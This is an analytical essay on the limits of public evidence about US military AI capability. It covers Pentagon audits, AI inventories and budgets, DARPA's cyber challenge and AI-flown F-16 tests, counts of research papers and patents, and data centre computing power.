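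The CIA attributed the change to having underestimated prices in the Soviet arms industry. If a tank costs twice as many roubles as analysts thought, the country is spending more on tanks than they estimated, but the army has no more of them. The correction therefore changed the estimated burden on the Soviet economy more than the estimated size of Soviet forces. Critics doubted that prices could account for the whole change, and pointed to secretly obtained cost data, including some on shipbuilding, that had conflicted with the CIA's figures.

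A decade after that revision, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that the CIA and its military counterpart had moved the start of a slowdown in Soviet spending from 1976 back to 1974. By the new dating, growth had already slowed when the CIA doubled its estimate.

One estimate was too high and the other too low, so these cases don't show whether to adjust US officials' current claims about China up or down. Budgets are an especially poor guide to military AI if nobody knows what a rival pays for its engineers and chips.

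### How far AI resembles cryptography

GCHQ's lead depended on conditions that only partly apply to AI. Most obviously, Cocks needed half an hour and no equipment, whereas training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of chips. A few people with pen and paper could think of a cheaper way to train one, but they would need a lot of computing power to find out whether it worked at scale. GCHQ's discovery also needed better computers before it was practical.

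When Ellis began, few people outside government worked on advanced cryptography, whereas AI companies now employ many of the leading AI researchers. Singh describes the government's old advantage as a one-way flow, in which government scientists could read academic papers but academics could not read theirs. DoD still has that advantage over universities, but less of it over AI companies, which no longer publish many of their most valuable methods.

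Cryptography also had few commercial customers until banks and other businesses began to need it. Their demand gave companies a reason to develop what GCHQ had set aside, and in 1996 the firm that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million. AI companies already have customers for better general-purpose models, so they have a strong reason to build them before a government does. There is far less commercial demand for software that recognises camouflaged vehicles or hostile radar, so DoD's position in that area is closer to GCHQ's before businesses needed cryptography.

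The best case for a secret lead is that DoD could get better results from the same model the companies have, by using secret data or working on problems that others neglect. Code-breaking is a good example. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Each result cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, and experts had missed both in years of review.

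Anthropic published its findings, but an intelligence agency with access to a similar model could have made them for the same price and kept them secret, much as IBM and the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis. Still, a company was the first to publish them, in a field where the NSA has specialised for decades. The NSA may have many such results of its own, but it can no longer assume that outsiders will take 16 years to find them.

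## Audits, inventories and budgets

DoD's AI is easier to study than Soviet missiles were because a few auditors can question the officials in charge and read their files. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published several reports on it for Congress since 2022, and DoD's own inspector general has also examined it.

These auditors study plans, records, staffing and contracts but don't run the models, so their reports contain far more about how DoD manages AI than about how well the AI works. They also can't publish everything they see. A 2022 GAO report is the public version of a sensitive one, and it omits the definitions DoD used to sort its AI projects. Auditors can also have trouble getting access to information. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that DoD and GAO agree on procedures for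 requests involving highly sensitive information.

### The October 2026 audit

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a report on "Responsible AI", DoD's name for its efforts to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. In the report, officials from CDAO, DoD's lead office for AI adoption, counted 378 uses of AI in the department as of February 2026. A use here means a specific situation in which someone employs AI, such as finding objects in drone video. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that the officials based the count on the data available, were still seeking more and thought the true total was probably higher.

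GAO also surveyed ten parts of DoD between June and August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. The ten were the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Their examples included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

Seven of the ten expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously once it was in use, and three did not know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. In four cases, no requirement for the system matched the department's principles for Responsible AI. GAO warned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Some of the answers may also have innocent explanations, since an office that found no risks may have been running a harmless tool.

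Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two written answers that bear more directly on capability. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and an Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. DoD may therefore have an excellent model on a classified network and still struggle to establish how well it does a particular military job.

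The office that is supposed to help with this had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the office's restructuring. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of DoD said they had problems in those months that the council could have helped with.

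In 2022 DoD set itself 64 tasks for putting Responsible AI into practice. By April 2026 it had completed about 55% of them, leaving 29 unfinished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's schedule, which called for 56% by the end of fiscal 2024 and 76% a year later. DoD was still short of its 2024 target 18 months after the deadline.

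The audit is better evidence that DoD has few people whose job is to check whether its AI can be trusted than that DoD is slow to adopt AI. DoD's leaders may have lost interest in the old tasks. The January 2026 AI strategy called for an "AI first" force and described Responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Having fewer people check its systems might even let DoD field them sooner. DoD originally argued the reverse, that soldiers would adopt AI faster if they had reason to trust it, and the audit does not settle which is right.

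No public auditor has the access to OpenAI's or the PLA's staffing plans that GAO has to DoD's. Comparing GAO's reports with a company's product announcements or a Chinese military newspaper therefore means comparing DoD's known faults with its rivals' advertised strengths.

### Why the counts cannot be compared

DoD's 378 AI uses are fewer than the 390 that NASA listed in an earlier audit of civilian agencies, covered by Federal News Network. NASA is a small fraction of DoD's size and is unlikely to use AI more than the armed forces do. The two figures come from different years and were counted under different rules. GAO noted that the civilian total of about 1,200 included planned as well as current uses. Three civilian agencies reported none.

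DoD's own totals are no easier to compare with each other:

| When | Total | What officials counted | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 685 | Budget projects and line items that include AI | Classified work; anything paid for from operating funds |
| During a GAO audit of 2024–2026 | More than 200 | AI-related activities on a classified list | The list is secret |
| February 2026 | 378 | Uses reported by parts of DoD | An unknown number of unreported uses |

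The unit counted changed from one total to the next, so the drop of about 70% and the near doubling that followed don't show that DoD's AI work shrank and then grew. One budget project can pay for several uses, and one use can draw on several projects. The totals also don't reflect the size of each use. GenAI.mil, with its million users, and an experiment involving five people could each count as a single use.

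Officials at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, CDAO's predecessor, compiled the 2021 inventory from budget documents. It left out classified work because, according to GAO, the documents for classified and operating expenses had not been fully converted into machine-readable form. The officials could not estimate how many activities they had missed. Agencies usually pay for software subscriptions from operating funds, so an inventory built this way would be particularly bad at measuring the adoption of commercial AI.

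The breakdown by service has similar problems. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives 215 projects for the Navy, 80 for the Air Force, 33 for the Marine Corps and about 125 for other defence organisations, which leaves about 230 for the Army. The Navy has nearly three times as many projects as the Air Force, but project counts don't measure how advanced each service's AI is.

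Only about 39 of the Navy's 215 projects in the inventory, and eight of the roughly 125 in other defence organisations, used procurement money, which pays for finished equipment. This suggests that most of DoD's unclassified AI was still in research and development in 2021. Officials at the military laboratories expected trouble getting it to the forces, according to C4ISRNET's *Hundreds of AI projects underway as Defense Department eyes future combat* (2022). This is some evidence that DoD's research was ahead of its adoption at the time, but it is now more than five years old and predates the department's purchases of chatbots.

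### Recommendations that remain open

GAO made seven recommendations in 2022, and DoD agreed with all of them. Six are now closed. Under the one still open, DoD would define which parts of the department are responsible for what when they work together on AI.

In February 2022 the deputy secretary of defense ordered a charter for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) by June of that year. Two years after the deadline the charter was still a draft, according to the DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the office's governance and buying of AI. Officials blamed the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policies. CDAO issued the charter in November 2024, but nine months later the department moved the office down a level and the charter needed updating. In August 2026 officials told GAO that they expected to finish the update, and a companion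 directive on the duties of the rest of the department, by April 2027.

GAO can close a recommendation even when DoD hasn't solved the problem. GAO had asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a platform where different parts of the department could build and test AI. DoD produced a plan, then abandoned the platform for other tools, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. GAO also closed its recommendation on a plan for a complete AI inventory after DoD sent a roadmap to the White House budget office. In 2026, CDAO officials were still looking for AI uses missing from the inventory.

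GAO reported in 2023 that DoD could not fully identify who worked on AI or which jobs required AI skills. The department had described the relevant types of work but had not marked them in its personnel databases, so it could not count its AI workers or forecast how many it would need. All three of the report's recommendations remain open, although DoD has partly addressed one by revising its personnel plan.

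The department promised to label the jobs by September 2026 and complete another step by March 2027, but said it needed more money. In October 2026 GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out the earlier recommendations, which is unusually strong pressure for work that is partly labelling. Without the labels, DoD cannot tell whether it is gaining or losing AI specialists.

### What DoD learned by buying AI

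GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) looks more closely at individual systems. It examines 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four at DoD: Maven, an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT, an Army programme to provide shared AI infrastructure and testing, and targeting software for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle.

Maven began without well-defined requirements because DoD wanted new tools as quickly as possible. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, later found that they could not hold companies to their weekly deliveries because the contracts had not specified what the companies owed. They have since added performance measures. They also began giving several companies small contracts and testing their products before making a large purchase. Maven's early speed therefore left DoD with weaker control over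 quality, which a measure of adoption based only on delay would miss.

Price can keep working software out of use. For the Army's XM-30 vehicle, companies proposed licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year for the targeting software. Across the planned fleet, the fees would have come to more than $500 million a year, on top of the cost of the vehicles, and the Army refused to pay them.

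Some officials who manage the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample thought that the quality of a supplier's service affected results more than that of its algorithms. If they are right, comparing DoD's models with a rival's would miss much of what determines whether either military benefits from them. These are the officials' impressions, and GAO did not measure either effect.

Civilian agencies share many of these problems. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Department of Homeland Security, reported too few technical experts, slow contracting and difficulty testing AI. Veterans Affairs officials said that an ordinary contract could take two years to award. DoD has an advantage in contracting because it can use flexible agreements that avoid many of the normal purchasing rules. It used them in July 2025 for deals worth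 up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. DoD's delays are therefore weak evidence that the military is worse than civilian agencies at adopting technology, though private companies have fewer rules to follow.

GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI, and DoD agreed to start doing so. The inspector general had also planned to examine how CDAO buys AI, but dropped that part in 2024 to focus on the overdue policies.

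### Fewer testers

In peacetime, operational testing comes closer than any of these audits to measuring military effect. Ordinary troops use a new system in conditions as much like war as the testers can arrange, with bad weather, jammed radios and an opponent who tries to defeat it. The services run most of these tests themselves. Congress did not trust them to judge their own weapons, so in 1983 it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which approves the test plans for major programmes and sends Congress an annual report on the results, part of which is public.

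In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. His memo called some of its work redundant and not required by law. The office must still produce its annual report, and the military services can still run tests. But about half as many people now have to check the results, while the department wants to field AI much faster.

AI also makes testing harder. Unlike a tank, a targeting system may have its AI model replaced twice in the six months after it passes its tests, and testers would have to repeat at least some of their work each time. Officials at the government's standards agency told GAO that there are no well-defined tests suitable for every kind of AI.

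DoD's policies had not caught up with this even before the cuts could have had much effect. In December 2025 GAO found that the department's testing rules were not fully consistent with leading practice, which includes involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. GAO made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). The audit covered weapons in general, not only AI.

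The cuts will make it harder for outsiders to tell good DoD AI from bad, because a clean report from an office with no time to look closely is much weaker evidence than one from a well-staffed office. They do not show that the AI itself has got worse.

### What counts as an AI budget

DoD's budget has no single line covering all AI spending. Officials compiling the 2021 inventory could not give Congress a total, because most AI is a component of something else, such as a radar or a logistics system. The department's information technology budget is a poor substitute, because its reporting rules exempt technology inside weapons and it accounted for only 135 of the 685 AI activities in the inventory, about a fifth.

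Any published figure for DoD's AI spending depends on what is counted. When DoD presented its fiscal 2026 budget request, it put $13.4 billion under "autonomy and autonomous systems". About $9.4 billion of that was for uncrewed aircraft, and only about $200 million was for AI and automation technology by itself. The $13.4 billion total is about 67 times the $200 million figure, yet either is a defensible measure of what DoD wanted to spend on AI.

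The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the DoD organisation for fielding autonomous weapons in large numbers, is a more extreme case. It had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration requested about $54.6 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much. Most of the request was for drones. Part of the increase came from moving existing programmes into the group, which does not add to the department's total budget. Much of the money depended on Congress passing a bill separate from the ordinary defence budget.

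A drone's price includes its airframe, motor, radio and often a warhead, so the headline figure does not show how much of the request is for AI. A 2% share would be about $1.1 billion, and a 20% share about $11 billion.

The choice of definition matters a great deal in comparisons with industry. GAO cites an estimate from Stanford University that corporate investment in AI exceeded $250 billion in 2024. Here is how several US government figures compare with it:

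| US government figure | Amount | Share of $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DoD request for AI and automation technology alone, 2026 | $0.2 billion | 0.1% |
| Maximum value of DoD's 2025 agreements with four AI companies | $0.8 billion | 0.3% |
| AI money for the whole government in a 2025 spending law | $1.7 billion | 0.7% |
| DoD request for autonomy, 2026 | $13.4 billion | 5% |
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group request, 2027 | $54.6 billion | 22% |

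The table mixes requests, maximums and money that Congress has approved, and it leaves out classified programmes. The corporate figure covers the whole world and includes takeovers, in which one company pays for AI that another has already built. Even so, no reasonable adjustment would bring the narrow government figures close to the corporate figure.

This is good evidence that DoD isn't openly trying to match the companies at building general-purpose models, but weak evidence about which models DoD can use. The companies spread their development costs over all their customers, so the department can buy access to a model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. The drone money, by contrast, is some evidence about military research and adoption.

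### Replicator

Even a well-defined budget shows only what a government plans to spend, not how much equipment it will get. In August 2023, DoD announced Replicator, a programme to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and aircraft. DoD planned to spend about $1 billion over two years to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then.

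Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle. A billion dollars for 3,000 systems would have been about $330,000 each, which is a lot for a small drone, although the programme also had to pay for uncrewed boats and control software. Some of the systems proved unreliable, and manufacturers could not make others cheaply or quickly enough. DoD also needed software that could coordinate drones from different companies.

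Hundreds of drones in two years was still fast for DoD, which often takes a decade to field a new weapon. The department kept some of the chosen systems secret, which makes the public total hard to check. Readers can also learn little about AI from a count of drones. The best-known model that DoD bought through Replicator, the Switchblade 600, was already on sale, and a human operator selects its target.

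Replicator gives a reason to doubt that a budget 240 times as large would produce anything close to 240 times as many useful drones, at least within a few years. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work, would have far more money but face the same shortage of production lines and tested software. Replicator is only one programme, however, so it cannot show how closely spending and results are related in general.

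The organisation is changing again. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites *The Intercept*. He also announced a related study led by Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril sells drones to DoD. Former defence officials told *The Intercept* that the plans were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse. If the new command takes over the group's programmes, the group's budget could fall as sharply as it rose even if DoD buys just as many drones.

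## Research programmes, publications and staff

DARPA publishes detailed results for a few of its AI programmes, and these are some of the best public evidence of what military research money has produced. For most other American and Chinese military research, outsiders see only papers, patents and the names of the people who wrote them, so analysts count those instead.

### Software that repairs software

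DARPA held the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI systems could find and fix security flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organisers took real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in them. They wrote most of the flaws themselves so that these could not have been in the AI models' training data. The teams' systems then ran unaided for about 143 hours. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed it.

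In the final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18, but Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25 in *SoK*, a study of the teams' code and the competition's records.

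DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" means any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw exists. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 of it on language models. That comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched, or 55 times the per-task figure. One good system working alone would have cost less, because the seven teams often solved the same problems.

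DARPA set the problem, ran the tests and paid the prizes, but built none of the systems. The winner, Team Atlanta, brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 in credits to every team, and about 94% of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

To judge how much the teams had added to these models, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them. Its patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic test, but experts found that 20 of those patches (38%) were wrong, often because they stopped the crash without removing its cause. The two highest-scoring teams got only 16–21% of their patches wrong, even though they also had to find the flaws. Their engineering therefore made commercial models considerably more reliable.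 But the tests used 2025 technology, and newer models may need less help. Several of the study's researchers also work at Georgia Tech.

Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points, and the runner-up, the New York company Trail of Bits, scored 219.4. Most of the gap came from system crashes. Preparing Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down the systems in second and third place. The scores therefore partly reflect how well the teams managed disk space, as well as the quality of their AI.

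### Fighters flown by AI

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme tested AI pilots in the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. DARPA reported in 2023 that the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had each flown different algorithms on it. Later that year the programme held the first dogfights between an AI-controlled F-16 and one flown by a human. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* noted that the Air Force would not say who won. The score is public for an earlier simulated contest, DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which an AI built by Heron Systems beat an F-16 pilot 5–0.

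Later reports describe harder tests. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin acknowledged that the X-62A had used AI to evade a simulated missile, according to AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026), a summary of a *Defense One* report. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights. An infrared sensor on the AI-controlled aircraft located the T-38, whereas earlier tests had fed the AI simulated target data. Lockheed built both the AI and the sensor. It does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

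DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, aims to extend this work beyond a single unusual aircraft. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with the VENOM kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the Air Force has converted a group of F-16s, so developers can flight-test more agents.

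The programme's next goal is combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. AI already routinely flies mock dogfights at close range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. James Valpiani, who then ran the programme, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in a real war and whether pilots could trust it.

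None of these accounts mentions a commercial language model. The Air Force Research Laboratory has trained its own agents in simulation on powerful computers and flown them on the X-62A. Its team can revise an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours. AI companies have no fighters to experiment with, and Lockheed says its agents used classified sensor data. DoD's research is therefore much more likely to be ahead of the AI companies' in air combat than in cybersecurity. It is less clear whether DoD is ahead of China, because DoD has not released the results of its live dogfights.

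### The laboratories

The Army's laboratory studies how soldiers and robots can operate as a team, a problem that AI companies have little reason to work on. Vance (2026), in *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*, reported on a showcase of this research in September. A showcase is good evidence of what a laboratory is working on but poor evidence of how well the technology works, because the laboratory chooses what to show.

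The Department of Energy's national laboratories can run experiments that no AI company could. In December 2022, scientists at Lawrence Livermore fired lasers at a capsule of fusion fuel and for the first time got more energy out than the lasers had delivered. Before the shot, they had estimated a better-than-even chance of success using a machine-learning model trained on simulations and corrected with earlier experiments. A single correct forecast proves little about the model's accuracy, but it is stronger evidence than a demonstration because the forecast could have been wrong.

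The other laboratories combine their own work with industry's. Los Alamos agreed in 2025 to run OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Sandia has been experimenting with an Intel computer that has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and imitates the brain to save power. Argonne, which does not design weapons, began training language models for science, called AuroraGPT. The Genesis Mission, a 2025 presidential initiative, aims to connect the laboratories' computers and data.

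The weapons laboratories have simulations and records of old nuclear tests that AI companies cannot normally see. Their designers depend on this data because the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The laboratories probably do the country's best AI research on nuclear weapons, since almost nobody else is allowed to do it, but this gives them no obvious advantage in building general-purpose models.

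### How analysts count military AI papers

Chinese defence universities rarely release test results as detailed as those of the AI Cyber Challenge. Analysts therefore search databases of papers and have to decide which papers are about AI, which are military and where the authors work.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a paper as AI if its title, abstract or full text contains at least one term from a list in English and Chinese. The count therefore includes papers that merely use AI. CSET then looks for military institutions among the authors' stated employers. Several countries have a National Defence University, so the analysts added "China" or "PLA" when searching for ambiguous names like this. Names also change. In 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare, and an old list of search terms would miss its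 successors.

CSET found that PLA universities published more AI research after 2017, and that AI made up 19% of their papers by 2020. Seven civilian universities with close defence ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, published even more, with about 7,600 AI papers in 2018. Their students are mostly civilians and much of their research has no military purpose. Including these universities in the count makes Chinese military AI research look much larger.

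The Strategic Support Force and the PLA's equipment department published very little, although analysts considered them important drivers of the PLA's work on AI. CSET suggests that their staff may have listed other employers or kept secret work out of journals. Publication counts were lowest where analysts had most reason to expect important work, which is a serious failure of the method.

Language can distort the counts just as badly. CSET's *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* covers authors who work directly for the security forces, but not research those forces fund elsewhere. These authors published 93% of their AI papers in Chinese. Suppose a Chinese military institute writes 1,000 papers at that rate and an American one writes 500, all in English. An English-language search would find about 70 Chinese papers and 500 American ones, making the American institute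 look about seven times as productive. China has since restricted foreign access to its main database of academic papers, which makes the error harder to correct.

Other analysts search for papers by subject. *Military Applications of Machine Learning* (2024) found that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and South Korea led in papers and citations, and that American universities and the US Army were especially prominent. But its main themes include psychological disorders and military medicine. A study that predicts depression among soldiers is military research in a sense, but it isn't evidence of whose drones are better.

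### Different measures, different leaders

The most recent large comparison covers whole countries, not only their armed forces. It comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, which counts papers in the most-cited tenth of each field. In the 2026 update, presented in The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, China leads in 69 of 74 technologies for 2021 to 2025, up from 66 in the previous five-year period. China has just overtaken the United States in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots.

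Citation counts do not always favour China. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* (2024) credits the United States with 1,066 highly cited papers (45% of the total) and China with 376 (16%). It counts citations up to 2022, so older papers had longer to collect them. By contrast, Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research*, based on a report by the head of the research-data company Digital Science, gives China more than 40% of the world's AI citations.

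ASPI also tracks where the researchers who wrote the most-cited papers now work. The United States leads on that measure, according to The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025).

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited AI papers, citations to 2022 | United States 1,066, China 376 | *A Bibliometric Analysis of Highly Cited Artificial Intelligence Publications* |
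| Share of citations in AI | China over 40% | Digital Watch |
| Technologies led, by papers in the most-cited tenth, 2021–2025 | China 69 of 74 | The Strategist |
| Current workplace of the most-cited authors, 2020–2024 | United States first, China and the EU close for second | The Strategist |

The definition of an institution affects the ranking. In the 2024 analysis, the United States ranks first among countries, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences has more highly cited AI papers than any other institution. The academy is a national network of more than 100 institutes, but the analysis compares it with single universities.

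ASPI says that China has a high chance of gaining a "monopoly" in 41 technologies, including autonomous systems and machine learning. It applies this label when a country publishes more than three times as many high-impact papers as its nearest rival and has at least eight of the ten leading institutions. "Monopoly" is misleading, because anyone can read and use published research. The finding is better evidence that China has a great many capable researchers in fields that matter to its armed forces.

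ASPI says its tracker measures research effort, not a country's current technology. Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University, similarly thinks the tracker measures academic momentum well but cannot capture a country's overall ability to innovate. His comments appear in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a repost of a *Nature* news report.

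Paper counts also omit secret research. In 1976, a count of papers on public-key cryptography would have put Stanford ahead of GCHQ, which had already developed the technique in secret. Paper counts today omit AI companies' unpublished methods, including those in natural language processing, where China has just taken the lead in papers.

### Papers that belong to both sides

Researchers usually acknowledge their funders in their papers, and analysts use these acknowledgements to find DoD-funded research. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged DoD support and had Chinese co-authors. The committee is critical of such collaborations. More than 700 of the papers involved institutions linked to China's defence research and industry. These papers cover all fields, from hypersonic flight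 to AI. The committee's "just over 50%" is a share of DoD-supported papers with Chinese co-authors, not of everything DoD funds.

A comparison of American and Chinese military research could count each of those 700 papers for both countries. More collaboration between them would then inflate both totals.

Deciding which Chinese institutions are military is difficult too. *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) covers only laboratories that China officially designates as defence laboratories. It found 45 that had published with American institutions, in nearly 1,800 papers between January 2019 and July 2025. Most of the 45 leave the word "defense" out of their official English names, so someone searching in English could easily mistake them for civilian laboratories. Stoff had earlier included any Chinese institution that belonged to the military or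 supported defence research. That broader definition produced about 27,000 joint papers over a slightly shorter period, roughly 15 times as many.

Only 313 of the nearly 1,800 papers acknowledged US federal funding, and most of the money came from the National Science Foundation, not DoD. Scientists from ten Department of Energy laboratories had also worked with the Chinese defence laboratories. Stoff and colleagues concede that shared authorship shows little about what each partner contributed, and that a paper may describe work done several years earlier.

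An acknowledgement of DoD funding doesn't make a paper military either. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) argues that DoD's goals shape even the basic research it pays for, and that academics who take the money are taking part in a military project. That may be right about their responsibility, but a Chinese laboratory can use a published general method for training AI models as easily as an American one can, so a paper describing such a method is weak evidence of an American military advantage.

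### Patents and people

China leads the United States in patents by even more than in papers. Digital Watch reports a tenfold lead in AI patent filings on some measures. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Fortune*, describes a study of nearly 14 million Chinese patents in all fields, which found that universities, rather than firms such as Huawei and Tencent, drove the country's patent boom. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* found that private Chinese firms cite patents from universities and state-owned companies slightly more often than those from other private firms, which suggests that many are useful, not worthless filings made to meet targets. It also concludes that China still learns more from America.

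The study also estimates a patent's value from the rise in its owner's share price on the day the patent office grants it. This method cannot value patents owned by the PLA's universities or DoD's laboratories, which have no shares.

According to *FedInvent DOD 2025 Analysis*, DoD funded 1,820 of the US patents granted in 2025. That total covers every field, not just AI, and excludes applications kept unpublished by secrecy orders. The contents of patents can be more useful than the count. Reuters journalists read patents and procurement notices from PLA-affiliated institutions and found that some of the institutions were using or seeking Huawei's AI chips (Taipei Times, 2025).

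Counts of AI staff are even less reliable than counts of papers and patents. A 2021 CSET report on what it called DoD's hidden AI workforce found that the department already had a "cadre" of AI experts. This fits with GAO's later finding that DoD could not identify its own AI staff. ASPI traces researchers through online profiles that link them to their publications, so it would miss engineers who don't publish, including most who work on secret projects.

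ASPI's finding that the United States leads in top researchers is also weak evidence about DoD, because it includes everyone who works at an American company or university. Even a perfect list of DoD employees would omit people who contribute to its AI programmes. The people who won the AI Cyber Challenge worked for universities and Samsung, and many of those who trained the X-62A to dogfight worked for contractors.

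## Computing power and the possibility of a secret frontier model

Outsiders can look for the chips, buildings and electricity that a frontier model needs, even when they cannot find the staff. The usual argument against a secret government model is that somebody would have noticed the computers. This became weaker in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of its recent models had needed less computing power than outsiders thought.

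### The machines in public view

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 96 large AI data centres. Their computers can draw 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand, by comparison, is 11 gigawatts. Because the sites use different chips, Epoch converts their capacity into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

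The largest site on that measure is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, with about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about a million, and the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic has just over 800,000. In mid-2024 the leading data centres had about 100,000, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

The Department of Energy's national laboratories have much smaller machines. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), the department promised two for Argonne National Laboratory: Equinox, with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so Equinox would have about 25,000 H100 equivalents, or 2% of Colossus 2's computing power.

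Equinox was due in 2026, but accounts of its progress conflict. NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century* quotes the company's Ian Buck as saying in May that it was "being stood up now". In June the website of Argonne National Laboratory still described Equinox as "in the planning stages". In November the Department of Energy reported that the first supercomputer deployed under its current AI programme was Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Equinox was therefore probably not yet in full use.

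Solstice is still at the planning stage, and its plans have changed. Buck said it would use Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted after the original announcement that it was unclear who was paying for the machine or exactly what research it was for.

Los Alamos, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, is getting two Vera Rubin machines, Mission and Vision. NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, expects to deploy them fully in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). They will help scientists assess the weapons without test explosions, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). Much of that work is secret, but the government announced the machines, their manufacturers and their chips well over a year before the first was due.

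DoD built its own supercomputers mainly for purposes other than AI. Its High Performance Computing Modernization Program, which dates from the early 1990s, runs five centres where engineers simulate such things as weather, aircraft and explosions. Narwhal, a Navy machine announced in 2020, had about 290,000 ordinary processor cores and only 112 Nvidia graphics chips, which together would match roughly 14 H100s. DoD has bought newer machines, and its intelligence agencies do not publish lists of theirs.

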